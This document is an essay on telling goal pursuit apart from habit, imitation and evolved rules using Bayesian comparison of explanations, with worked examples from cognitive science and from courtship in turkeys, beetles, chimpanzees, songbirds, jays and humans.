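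Soares adds that the target someone reorients towards may differ from the one an observer would guess. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that they wanted other things, which had merely tended to produce descendants.

Soares says his claim seems almost tautological. If reorienting just means succeeding despite obstacles, nothing could count against the claim. To test it, we have to measure reorientation separately from success, by introducing a new obstacle and recording whether the next steps favour the same end as before. Finishing a long but predictable task by following a script wouldn't refute the claim, because it is about a world full of surprises. It would count against the claim if we found individuals that regularly completed long tasks with many unfamiliar obstacles,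 without outside help, and changed course in ways that didn't consistently favour any end.

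## Scoring the explanations against each other

Different tests can point to different explanations. Someone may do less of something when its outcome loses its worth, but never look for another way to get that outcome. To weigh mixed results, we can ask how probable each explanation made them. According to Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation *E* after an observation *O* is

$$P(E\mid O) = \frac{P(O\mid E)\,P(E)}{\sum_{E'} P(O\mid E')\,P(E')},$$

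where the sum runs over every explanation on our list.

### An illustrative case

Every spring Vera scatters crushed eggshells around the lettuces in her pots. She may do it because she wants lettuces and expects the shells to keep slugs away, because the sight of seedlings triggers an old habit, or because her father does it. One summer her neighbours give her more lettuce than she can eat, and she scatters fewer shells. The next year she wants her own lettuces again but has run out of eggshells. She stands the pots in trays of water, which she has never seen anyone do.

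The numbers below are invented for illustration. The three explanations start with equal odds, and we chose the probabilities before we watched Vera.

| Explanation | Probability of fewer shells | Probability of a new method | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 93% |
| Habit | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Imitation | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 3% |

The first observation is four times as probable under the goal explanation as under habit, and the second is six times as probable, so together they are 24 times as probable. If Vera had scattered as many shells as ever but still thought of the trays, the products would be 0.12, 0.08 and 0.035. The goal explanation would then have a probability of only 51%, with habit at 34% and imitation at 15%.

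Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the observations are independent given each explanation. For example, it assumes that if Vera acts out of habit, learning that she scattered fewer shells would not make the trays any more likely. This assumption could be wrong. A new job might have upset all her routines for two years, which would explain both why she neglected the shells and why she later improvised. If the probability of the trays under habit, given that she had scattered fewer shells, were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the final probability of habit would be 17%.

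The list also leaves out a fourth explanation, that Vera copied the eggshells from her father but uses them because she wants lettuces. The original goal explanation then has to mean that she came up with the eggshells herself. Suppose that under the fourth explanation, fewer shells has a probability of 0.8 and a new method 0.5, slightly below the original goal explanation's 0.6 because people sometimes stick to methods they learned from others. If all four explanations start out equally likely, the probability is 52% that she came up with the eggshells herself and 44% that she copied them but uses them for her own goal. Habit and plain imitation get about 2% each.

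We can still be confident that a goal controls what Vera does, but we hardly know whether she copied the method. To find out, we would have to ask whether she used eggshells before she first saw her father do it. The combined probability of goal control has risen from 93% to 96%, but only because two of the four explanations now involve it, which raises its starting probability from one-third to one-half. If those two had shared the original one-third, the figure would have stayed at 93%.

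### Working backwards from a path to a goal

The same rule can help us find out which goal someone has. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model how someone would plan for each possible goal and then work backwards from what she did:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, surroundings}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, surroundings})\,P(\text{goal}\mid\text{surroundings}).$$

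Their planner usually takes the cheapest route but sometimes makes mistakes. A parameter *β* sets how reliable it is. Suppose a walker can reach the station by a path that costs her 5 units of effort or one that costs 7. She takes the shorter path with probability

$$\frac{e^{-5\beta}}{e^{-5\beta}+e^{-7\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}},$$

which is 98% if *β* is 2 but only 60% if *β* is 0.2. If she takes the longer path, this counts strongly against the station as her goal only if we assume she plans carefully.

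Baker and colleagues also compared assumptions about goals. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way. If she can have only one fixed goal, we have to conclude that she moves erratically. If her goal can change, she may have changed her mind. If she can have subgoals, she may have posted a letter before setting off for her real destination.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. The researchers paused the animation and asked them how likely each goal was. The model with changeable goals matched people's answers best. When a wall blocked the way to two goals, for instance, people rated both about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall and stepped towards one. A simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, matched their answers less closely.

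This is evidence about how people infer goals, but it can't show that something has a goal. The researchers had told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Participants had no way to answer that a dot was repeating a habit, and the models didn't include that possibility either.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, add the possibility that there is no goal. They simulated a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses its next move by what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons and usually makes the best available move. With equal starting odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

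$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path}) = \frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{path}\mid\text{device})}.$$

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

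On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then turned towards another. As long as agents could have only one goal, the device explanation fitted far better. Once Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, the agent explanation fitted overwhelmingly better. Without that version, they would have wrongly concluded that the triangle had no goal.

A high probability may also mean only that the other explanations on the list are worse. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the device explanation got a probability of 92%, but it didn't fit well either. Assuming that the triangle picked each of its four moves with equal chance would have made the path about 20 times as probable as the device explanation did.

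The comparison also doesn't distinguish goal pursuit from most habits. A rat that has learned from long practice which way to turn at each place in a maze may run straight to the food. The devices in the simulation can't do this, because they don't respond to where they are. The rat would therefore count as an agent even if it kept running to the food when it no longer wanted it.

### Comparing choices with chance

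MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score for how much better we can predict an individual's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice between *n* options, the score for a utility function *U* is

$$G_U = \max_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln p_\beta(a\mid s)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad p_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(s,a')}}.$$

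Here *p* is the probability that a noisy maximiser of *U* would choose option *a* in situation *s*. We average over what the individual actually does and choose the *β* that gives the best predictions. For a series of choices, we add the terms for each choice.

Suppose a mouse can see whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let *U* be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The noisy maximiser that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires *β* = ln 2. The score is

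$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that picks a side at random scores 0. We can read the score as the strength of the evidence against random choice. After 20 choices, a score of 0.19 per choice typically gives odds of about 47 to 1 in favour of the noisy cheese-seeker over random choice.

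A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, but this wouldn't help with someone who wants to win at chess but plays badly.

The score compares the goal only with chance, so a mouse that turns towards cheese out of habit can also get the highest score, 0.69. We could let the mouse eat until it no longer wants cheese and then measure again. If it still scores 0.69, the goal of getting cheese predicts its choices perfectly even though it doesn't want any.

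The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If *U* is allowed to depend on the mouse's own movements, any mouse that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, just as Shah's function fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing outcomes that don't include the actions.

### No cheese, vague goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. They argue that the mouse would count as pursuing cheese whatever it did, under the definition as MacDermott and colleagues put it in words.

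The formula avoids this result. If all options have the same utility, the noisy maximiser chooses at random for every *β*, so the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that an individual always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, and that it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. They are right, but this isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence. We can't tell from a mouse's movements whether it wants cheese if they make no difference to whether it gets any. To find out, we would have to put it in a maze that does contain cheese.

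Their second objection is about how precisely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated agent could reach its goal in any of several squares. When more squares counted as the goal, the agent's score for that goal fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. But the agent always went to the nearest of these squares, so its score for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest ones stayed high.

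We can answer part of this objection by experiment. If we replace the cheese with bread, a hungry mouse should still come, but a mouse that wants only cheese should not. But each test separates only the goals we have thought of, and we can always describe a goal in more detail. This limit matters when the descriptions lead to different predictions about a situation we care about.

The third objection arises when two mice compete for the cheese. If one walks away from it, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to send its rival the wrong way. To work out its best move, we need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Methods for such problems exist, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

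An experimenter could simplify the problem by replacing the second mouse with a robot that behaves in a known way. The first mouse then faces an ordinary environment, although it may treat a robot differently from a rival. This doesn't work when we want to explain what two free individuals do to each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores measure how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They are right about the scores, which change with the outcomes and alternatives we consider. But there may still be a fact about whether the mouse's current desire for cheese controls its movements. We can change that desire and see whether the movements change, which is better evidence than a closer fit to the same movements.

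### A habit that looks like planning

Leaving out an alternative caused a similar problem in the two-step task, which researchers have often used to measure planning in people. The task works like choosing between a red and a blue ferry. The red one usually goes to the west island and the blue one to the east, but each goes to the other island on 30% of trips. Once you land, you choose between two boxes. Each box's chance of holding a coin changes slowly, between 25% and 75%.

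Suppose you take the red ferry, land on the east island by chance, and find a coin. If you plan, you will probably take the blue ferry next, because it usually goes east. If you have only a cached value for each ferry, the coin makes you more likely to take the red one again. Researchers therefore treat a tendency to switch ferries after such a trip as a sign of planning, and a tendency to repeat any choice that earned a coin as a sign of habit.

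Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, show that a fixed rule can also produce the sign of planning:

| Last trip | Next ferry |
|---|---|
| Coin on the west island | Red |
| No coin on the west island | Blue |
| Coin on the east island | Blue |
| No coin on the east island | Red |

A person or animal could learn this rule through long practice and then follow it without thinking about where the ferries go. In simulations of a simplified task, with more reliable ferries and a larger difference between the islands, the rule produced the sign of planning strongly, but in the original task it did so only weakly.

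Suppose the sign of planning has a probability of 0.9 if someone plans, 0.1 if she has simple cached values and 0.8 if she follows the fixed rule. If we compare only the first two explanations and treat them as equally likely at the start, we will be 90% sure that she plans once we see the sign. If we add the third and treat all three as equally likely at the start, we will be only 50% sure.

A researcher can tell the two apart by looking further back, because someone who follows the rule responds only to her last trip, while a planner's choice also depends on earlier ones. But Akam and colleagues describe another strategy that this check can't distinguish from planning. Someone using it keeps track of which island currently seems better and has a fixed response for each case. They could distinguish her choices from a planner's by calculating how probable each strategy made them, but a researcher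 can do this only after thinking of both strategies.

A better experiment can also make the fixed rule useless. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally swaps where the ferries usually go. A coin on the east island then has no lasting connection with the blue ferry, so always taking the blue ferry after finding a coin there doesn't work well.

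The supposed sign of habit can mislead too. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that kept revising its beliefs about where the ferries went. If it relied mostly on its latest trip, and the red ferry had just taken it to the east island, where it found a coin, it expected the red ferry to go east again and took it. It therefore tended to repeat whatever had earned a coin, even though it was planning. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare similarly argued that people can seem to act partly out of habit because they plan with a different understanding of the task from the experimenter's.

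People may also have little reason to plan. In simulations of the original task, a planner and a learner with simple cached values each found a reward on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice. If planning takes effort, people who can plan may reasonably choose not to.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) checked the two signs against a devaluation test. In the first experiment, 90 people earned gold and silver coins in two games and paid one cent for every choice. The researchers then announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. People who had shown the sign of planning more strongly were better at stopping play for the worthless coins. In a second experiment, 95 people chose between an action that usually led to worthless coins and one that usually led to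 valuable ones, and the result was similar. How well people had understood the instructions didn't explain the connection.

The sign of planning is therefore informative about people in this task. But the supposed sign of habit didn't predict who would keep playing for worthless coins in either experiment, so it is a doubtful measure of habit.

### Which explanation should be the default?

Vera's explanations started with equal odds, but many people would start habit or imitation with higher odds. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised in 1894 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. Schmied also appeals to simplicity when he argues that people copy their plans.

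The probabilities we start with can affect the result. If habit began at 80% and the other two explanations at 10% each, the same observations of Vera would put the goal explanation at 73% instead of 93%, and habit at 24%. We therefore need a good reason to favor one explanation at the start.

Simplicity is a less clear reason than it seems. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes habits in the usual way, as simpler associations between a stimulus and a response. But many simple associations can be complicated together, as with Schmied's copied patterns. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, a device needs a response for each of 24 combinations of what is in front of it and its last move. With four possible moves, listing the responses takes 48 bits, while specifying which of four balloons an agent wants takes only 2.

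This comparison unfairly favours goals because it doesn't count the machinery for planning. Orseau and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They note that if planning counts against devices but not against agents, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty on goals, but the size of the penalty is a matter of judgement. Counting the effort of learning a map would favour habits again, unless the animal needs the map for other things anyway.

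A short description of a system's behavior also needn't match how the system works inside. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can choose strong moves from the board position without searching ahead. Describing how it does this would take a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. With a thermostat, the goal and the mechanical rule are about equally simple. "It wants to win" may be the best way to predict the moves that part of AlphaGo chooses, but it doesn't show that the part represents winning and works out how to get there.

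Explaining a behaviour as imitation also relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The individual must have someone to copy, be able to copy the behaviour, and somehow select this example from many others. If Vera has never seen anyone use eggshells, imitation is a poor default explanation, however simple it is.

It is better to go by how often each explanation has proved right in similar cases. Experimenters have repeatedly failed to make people insensitive to devaluation through a few days of practice, so habit shouldn't have a large initial advantage as an explanation of behavior in a new laboratory task. It should have a larger one for someone's route to work. When a chick approaches food, an evolved rule should be considered much more likely at the outset than either habit or goal pursuit.

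Further evidence can overcome a wrong default if the explanations predict different things. Suppose habit starts a thousand times as probable as a goal, and each new test favours the goal by 4 to 1. Five independent tests would make the two about equally probable. Watching Vera scatter eggshells for another five ordinary springs would not change the odds, because both explanations predict that she will.

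## Courtship put through the tests

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that goal-directed behaviour is "extremely widespread" in nature, and listed courtship among his examples. Schmied seems to say the opposite about people. He thinks nobody makes long-term plans to get sex without a socially learned story to support them, and that many people never make such plans.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. As Okasha explains, Mayr called a process goal-directed if it stops when it reaches a certain endpoint and an evolved program guides it there. A bird whose display is pure instinct meets this definition, even if the bird represents nothing. Mayr used "purposive" for the behaviour of animals that represent the endpoint and act in order to reach it. He thought such behaviour was also common in mammals and birds, and this is the claim the tests for goal pursuit can check.

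### Which outcome?

Courtship can lead to offspring, mating, a lasting bond or the approval of others, and any of these might be the goal. Suppose a man keeps taking a colleague to concerts. If he wants to father children with her, he should lose interest when he learns that she can't have any. If he wants sex, this news shouldn't matter, but he should lose interest when she says that she only wants to be friends. If he wants a lasting bond, it should matter to him that she is about to emigrate. If he wants his friends to admire him, he only needs them to hear about the concerts.

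An animal's goal in courting may differ from what courtship evolved to achieve. Okasha notes that when a bird dances to attract mates, it seems to make little difference whether we call this the dance's function or its goal. But he also discusses plankton that move up and down in the water as the light changes. They respond to the light, while the benefit is probably that they avoid predators. Similarly, a courting animal may respond to a partner's posture or colour, while the benefit is offspring it knows nothing about.

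### Turkeys and beetles that court the wrong thing

In the 1950s and 1960s, Martin Schein and Edgar Hale studied what makes male turkeys court. They showed the males a model of a female and removed parts of it. The males still courted when only a head on a stick remained, and they preferred this to a headless body.

A male turkey will court a hen's head on a stick. He shouldn't do this if he courts in order to mate or have offspring and understands what mating requires. The body is visibly missing, so to say that he wants to mate and mistakes the head for a hen, we would have to suppose he doesn't know a hen needs a body. The simpler explanation is that a hen's head triggers his display. The result doesn't rule out a less demanding goal, such as getting close to a hen's head, and it doesn't show what controls the later stages of courtship with a live hen.

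Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported a similar case in 1983. In Western Australia, they found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. The bottles were shiny and had small bumps near the base, much like the females' wing covers. When the researchers put out more bottles, beetles mounted these too and stayed until someone removed them. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit him.

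A beetle is more likely than a turkey to be making a mistake, because a bottle may look to him like an unusually attractive female. Mounting it therefore doesn't rule out the goal of mating with a female. His failure to leave is more informative, because he should eventually have given up if he was pursuing a successful mating and could tell whether he was succeeding. He may have been unable to tell, as with other animals that mate with decoys. We could test whether he was looking for a female by putting one next to the bottle after he has spent an hour on it. If he ignores her, he probably wasn't.

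Neither case shows that a species has no goals in courtship, because a cue can trigger one part of courtship while a goal controls another. A photograph can arouse a man who knows it is a photograph, and the same man may spend a year planning how to win over his neighbour.

### The chimpanzees that stopped knocking

Male chimpanzees in Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire invite females to mate by kicking with a heel, knocking with their knuckles, tearing leaves or shaking branches. According to the Max Planck Society's *Dialects in chimpanzees*, four neighbouring communities used these gestures at different rates between 2013 and 2024. Females move between the communities, so genetic differences are unlikely to explain the variation. In *Signal traditions and cultural loss in chimpanzees*, Malherbe, Kpazahi and colleagues (2025) conclude that the differences are cultural.

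All the males in one of these communities, the North group, used the knuckle-knock before 2004. Poaching and other human disturbance then shrank the group and left it without adult males for several years. Young males have since grown up, but nobody has seen a male there use the knuckle-knock in 20 years. The news site Mongabay reports that the heel-kick has replaced it.

This was an accidental version of the test that removes the example to copy. The young males started inviting females without a knuckle-knocking male to copy, but they apparently needed one to use that gesture themselves. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that males in the group may have had less use for the gesture because they no longer had to compete with one another for females.

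The dates give some support to this second explanation. Mongabay reports that a poacher killed the last adult male, Nino, in 2008. If males stopped knuckle-knocking in about 2004, at least one adult male stopped before he was killed. He had done it himself, so a lack of males to copy can't explain why he stopped. Young males who grew up after 2004 would then have had nobody to copy, so each explanation could be right for a different generation.

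A long absence also doesn't prove that chimpanzees can't reinvent a gesture. *Symbolic Signal Use in Wild Chimpanzee Gestural Communication* mentions that leaf-clipping, in which a chimpanzee noisily tears up leaves, reappeared in Taï's South group after a two-year gap, when a new male was taking over as leader. Chimpanzees in Budongo, Uganda, use the knuckle-knock too, but not to attract mates. Chimpanzees may inherit a large set of possible gestures and learn from others which to use for each purpose.

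In *Dialects in leaf-clipping and other leaf-modifying gestures between neighbouring communities*, Badihi, Graham and colleagues (2023) report a similar difference in Budongo. When they couldn't see exactly what a chimpanzee had done, they examined the torn leaves it left behind. Two neighbouring communities both used several ways of tearing or dropping leaves, mainly to invite sex, but each strongly preferred a different one. The researchers think the preferences are at least partly social. Competition might also contribute, because one community has about as many adult males as females, while the other has about twice as many females as males. The gestures differ in how much noise they make, which could matter when rivals are near.

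A male may copy his gesture from others and still use it in order to mate. If he wants to mate, he has good reason to use the gesture that local females recognise, so we would expect conformity within a group from both goal pursuit and plain copying. Calling the action a "gesture" doesn't settle the question either, because researchers often include a goal in the definition. *What we know and don't know about great ape cultural communication*, for example, defines gestures as actions performed with the goal of influencing the recipient.

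### Waiting, persisting and hiding from rivals

An ape's response to a failed gesture is more informative. In an experiment that Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne published in 2007, captive orangutans begged from a person who had one food they liked and another they didn't. The orangutans tended to repeat the gestures they had already used when the person handed over only half of the good food, and to try other gestures when the person gave them the food they didn't like. A fixed response to the sight of food doesn't explain this difference.

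These orangutans wanted food, but researchers could look for the same pattern in courtship. Suppose a male chimpanzee shakes a branch and then waits, watching the female. If she comes halfway and stops, he should shake the branch again. If she walks off, he should try something else, and once they have mated he should stop. This would be good evidence that her response controls what he does, but weaker evidence that he represents the mating, because he might have learned which gesture works after each response.

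Another test is how males gesture around rivals. Roberts and Roberts (2015), in *Gestural Communication and Mating Tactics in Wild Chimpanzees*, followed six adult males in one of the Budongo communities. The males favoured silent gestures over noisy ones when a higher-ranking male was present but looking away, and noisy gestures when he was absent or looking at them.

Part of this pattern fits a male who wants to mate without interference. A rival who is looking away can still hear a noisy gesture, so a silent one is safer. When no rival is nearby, the noise doesn't matter. But a noisy gesture doesn't help the male hide anything from a rival who is already watching. Roberts and Roberts think that a male uses noise to pressure a female whose interests conflict with his, and that this conflict is greater when the rival is watching or absent. However, they also found that females approached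 males more often when the rival was absent, which is hard to reconcile with greater conflict.

A male could also have learned a rule such as "be quiet when a rival has his back turned". To test this, we could look for times when a rival faces the male but dense leaves block the rival's view. A male who is hiding his courtship from the rival should use silent gestures then too, whereas one who responds only to the rival's posture should be noisy. Roberts and Roberts recorded how well the males could see each other, so a larger, similar study could make the comparison.

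### A song learned from a tutor

A young zebra finch learns his song by imitating an older male and later sings it to females. As an adult, he also corrects the song when something alters it. Zai, Stepien and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird*, tested whether finches can make such corrections without practice or without hearing themselves.

The researchers played a burst of noise whenever a bird sang a certain syllable too low, or in other birds too high. Over several days, the birds shifted the pitch of the syllable to avoid the noise. When the noise stopped, birds that could sing and hear normally returned to the original pitch within a few days. Three other groups couldn't do so freely:

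- Eight birds couldn't sing for about five days after the shift. When they sang again, 89% of the shift remained on average, but after four more days of singing only 30% did.
- Ten birds lost their hearing right after the shift. They didn't fully recover the original pitch, but they moved towards it by about as much as their pitch had recently varied.
- Eight birds were already deaf when the researchers shifted their pitch, using a light that went out briefly instead of noise. They didn't move back at all.

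The last two groups were both deaf when they had the chance to recover, but only the birds that had heard their song go wrong moved back towards the original. Zai and colleagues conclude that these birds had planned a correction and carried out part of it without hearing the result.

*Daily singing of adult songbirds functions to maintain song performance* suggests a simpler way a song could recover. Birds' songs changed after a period when they couldn't sing, but daily singing largely restored them, even in birds that couldn't hear. Singing might keep the song in shape through physical exercise. But this doesn't explain the difference between Zai and colleagues' deaf groups, because the birds that had never heard the shift didn't recover, even though they sang more in the first two hours than the birds that had heard it.

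Zai and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a complicated form of forgetting, in which the shifted pitch fades only in birds that heard it. They tested whether birds return to an old pitch, not whether the birds can plan a new one. Even if the finches do plan, their goal in this experiment was to match a song they had copied. The test involved no female, so it doesn't show that finches sing to mate.

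To test that, we could arrange for a female to approach only when a male sings the syllable at the shifted pitch. After the noise stops, he should keep the new pitch if he wants her to approach, but return to the old one if he mainly wants to match his tutor. He might also return to the old pitch because he can't hold the new one, so we would first have to check that he can.

### Male jays that noticed what their partners had eaten

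Male Eurasian jays feed their partners during the breeding season. Ostojić, Shaw and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence suggesting that desire-state attribution may govern food sharing in Eurasian jays*, changed the food's value to the female rather than to the male. A male watched his partner eat her fill of either wax moth larvae or mealworms. When he could then feed her both kinds, he gave her less of the one she had just eaten.

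In one comparison, the male hadn't seen what his partner ate, and he didn't adjust what he gave her. This suggests that he wasn't just responding to how she behaved when he offered her food. In another, he couldn't share with her, and seeing her eat didn't change which food he took for himself, so the sight of her meal hadn't put him off that food.

The results count against a habit of always handing over the same food, and the males had nobody to copy during the test. They seem to have wanted to give their partners something the partners would like. But the male that hadn't seen his partner eat is a problem for this explanation too, because he should have started to adjust if he wanted to please her and could tell from her reactions which food she preferred. Perhaps her reactions gave him too little information.

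A simpler explanation is that males follow a rule such as "give her less of what she has just been eating". Such an evolved rule would give a female a varied diet without requiring the male to know what she wants. Ostojić, Cheke and Shaw (2016) also acknowledge that a male may respond to his partner's behaviour while she eats. She might slow down or ignore the food, and he could react to that without understanding that she has had enough.

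We could test the simple rule by letting a male watch his partner eat only a few mealworms, so that she still wants more. If he is responding to her appetite, he should keep giving her mealworms, but if he is following the rule, he should give her fewer. We would also need to check that she still wants them by seeing what she chooses for herself.

In a further experiment, reported in *Can male Eurasian jays disengage from their own current desire*, Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2014) made the male's own appetite conflict with his partner's. They let nine males eat their fill of one of two foods. The females had eaten the same food, the other food or their ordinary diet. If a male is tired of mealworms and his partner is tired of wax moth larvae, he will tend to give her larvae if he considers only his own appetite and mealworms if he considers only hers.

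When both birds were tired of the same food, the males shared less of it. When they were tired of different foods, the males' sharing didn't clearly follow either bird's appetite, but it differed significantly from their sharing when the appetites matched. The males had eaten the same foods in both cases, so what the female had eaten must have made some difference. The males could also eat or hide the food they took from the experimenter, and their choice of what to take followed their own appetites throughout.

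The same group later checked whether the experimenters might have unintentionally influenced the birds. In Ostojić, Legg and colleagues' *Experimenter expectancy bias does not explain Eurasian jays’ (Garrulus glandarius) performance*, one person fed the female and a second, who didn't know what she had eaten, offered food to the male and recorded what he did. The males again shared less of the kind of food their partners had eaten.

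This supports the original result, but not very strongly. Only six of the eight pairs were left, because one failed a preliminary test and another shared nothing, possibly because the day was too hot. The researchers reported a probability of 0.031, which is the chance of a difference this large in the expected direction if what the female had eaten had no effect. It corresponds to two of the 2⁶ = 64 ways of assigning a direction to each pair's difference. If they had counted differences in both directions, as they did in 2014, the probability would have been about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

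*Male New Zealand robins (Petroica longipes) cater to their mate's desire* reports a similar effect in wild birds, which makes it less likely that the jays' behaviour is a product of captivity. But females may be able to signal which food they want, and a male can respond to a signal without keeping track of his partner's appetite.

If jays understand what others want in general, they should use this knowledge outside courtship too. For example, a jay hiding food in front of a possible thief should take more care to protect whichever food the thief currently wants. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* describes five experiments that found no convincing sign of this. Male jays may therefore have a special sensitivity to what their partners have eaten rather than a general understanding of desires. Their behaviour would still be flexible, but closer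 to an evolved rule than the original result suggests.

### Scripts, partners and ideals

People learn a lot about courtship from others. In the early 1990s, Suzanna Rose and Irene Frieze asked American students to list what happens on a typical first date and what had happened on a recent one of their own. The two lists were similar. The man usually asked the woman out, planned the date and paid, while the woman mostly responded to what he did. Psychologists call this kind of shared sequence a dating script.

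Scripts support the weak version of Schmied's claim, that people learn the steps of their plans from others, but they are poor evidence that scripts alone control what people do. Someone who wants a second date has a reason to follow the script, because the other person knows what the steps mean. If he invented his own way of asking her out, she might not realise that he had asked. A script for a first date also doesn't determine whom he invites.

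The script also ends long before most courtships do. In *Modeling Mate Choice in Monogamous Mating Systems with Courtship*, Simão and Todd treat courtship as a long period in which both partners can still change their minds. Their simulated individuals meet possible partners over time and prefer those of higher "quality". Two individuals become a couple if they agree to court and then stay together for a fixed number of steps. Until then, either can leave for someone else who will accept them.

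One of their rules compares the value of staying with the value of switching. A partner is worth more the higher their quality and the more reproductive time remains when the courtship ends. Suppose an individual has *R* steps of life left, a full courtship takes *K* steps, and the current one has lasted *c* steps. If *q*ₐ is the quality of the alternative and *q*_d that of the current partner, the rule says to try to switch when

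$$\frac{q_a}{q_d} > 1 + \frac{c}{R-K}.$$

If *R* is 50 and *K* is 20, the alternative has to be about 17% better after 5 steps (*c* = 5) and 50% better after 15. The individual becomes harder to tempt because switching means starting a new courtship. The rule doesn't include growing attachment or habit, though an observer might describe the behavior as either.

We could distinguish the rule from habit by looking at how much time is left. With *R* at 30 and *c* at 15, the rule would require an alternative two and a half times as good. A habit should depend on how often someone has repeated the behaviour, not on how many years remain. But people with less time left may also meet fewer alternatives, so we would need to compare people whose alternatives are equally good.

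In Simão and Todd's simulation, individuals who could switch partners during courtship did better than those who considered partners one at a time and committed to the first who was good enough. The simulation also matched human data on mating rates and similarity between partners better than earlier models did. This shows that simple rules can produce realistic courtship patterns, but it doesn't show that people calculate anything or that they want what the rules maximise. Reproductive success, the outcome in the model, could be an as-if goal.

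Couples can end up similar in attractiveness even when nobody is looking for a similar partner. Correlations between real partners' attractiveness are about 0.4 to 0.6, which researchers in the 1960s took to mean that people look for someone as attractive as themselves. Simão and Todd describe an earlier simulation by Kalick and Hamilton in which everyone preferred the most attractive partner they could get, and the correlation was still 0.55. The most attractive people paired up first and left the pool, so the others had to choose among those who remained.

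Asking people what they want gives only a rough guide to what they choose. In a study published in 2025, led by the psychologist Paul Eastwick, more than 10,000 people in 43 countries rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits in a partner, then described and evaluated an actual or desired partner. People evaluated partners more highly if they matched their ideals, with an effect of about 0.19 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect statistical relationship. The effect fell to about 0.11 when the researchers accounted for most people wanting similar things. For single traits, the average effect was only about 0.04.

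People may still have goals in courtship despite these small effects, but not know how to describe what they want. For example, both men and women said that attractiveness mattered less to them than it did in their evaluations. The results do mean that a goal explanation can fail because we relied on the person's own account of the goal. If a woman says she is looking for someone ambitious and then courts a man who isn't, that is evidence against her stated goal, but she may still be pursuing another one.

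### A suitor and his flowers

Emil and Rosa sing in the same choir. Every Friday before rehearsal he buys her flowers at a stall by the station, and afterwards he walks her home. He says he wants to spend his life with her. He might also be repeating a Friday habit, courting her as his friends court others, or trying to impress those friends. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation if something changed.

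| What changes | He wants a life with Rosa | Habit | Copying | He wants his friends' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He stops wanting a relationship with her | Stops courting her before he next sees her | Still buys flowers when he passes the stall | Continues as long as his friends court this way | Continues while they admire it |
| Rosa becomes unavailable | Stops, unless he thinks this may change | Still buys flowers for a while | Does whatever other suitors do in this case | Does whatever his friends would admire |
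| Flowers turn out to make her ill | Drops them at once and looks for something she would like | Keeps buying them, or slips back into it | Switches only to another customary gift | Chooses whatever will impress his friends |
| He can meet her only in an unfamiliar way | Tries it if it isn't too costly | Goes to choir as usual | Stalls until someone shows him how | Tries it if his friends will hear about it |

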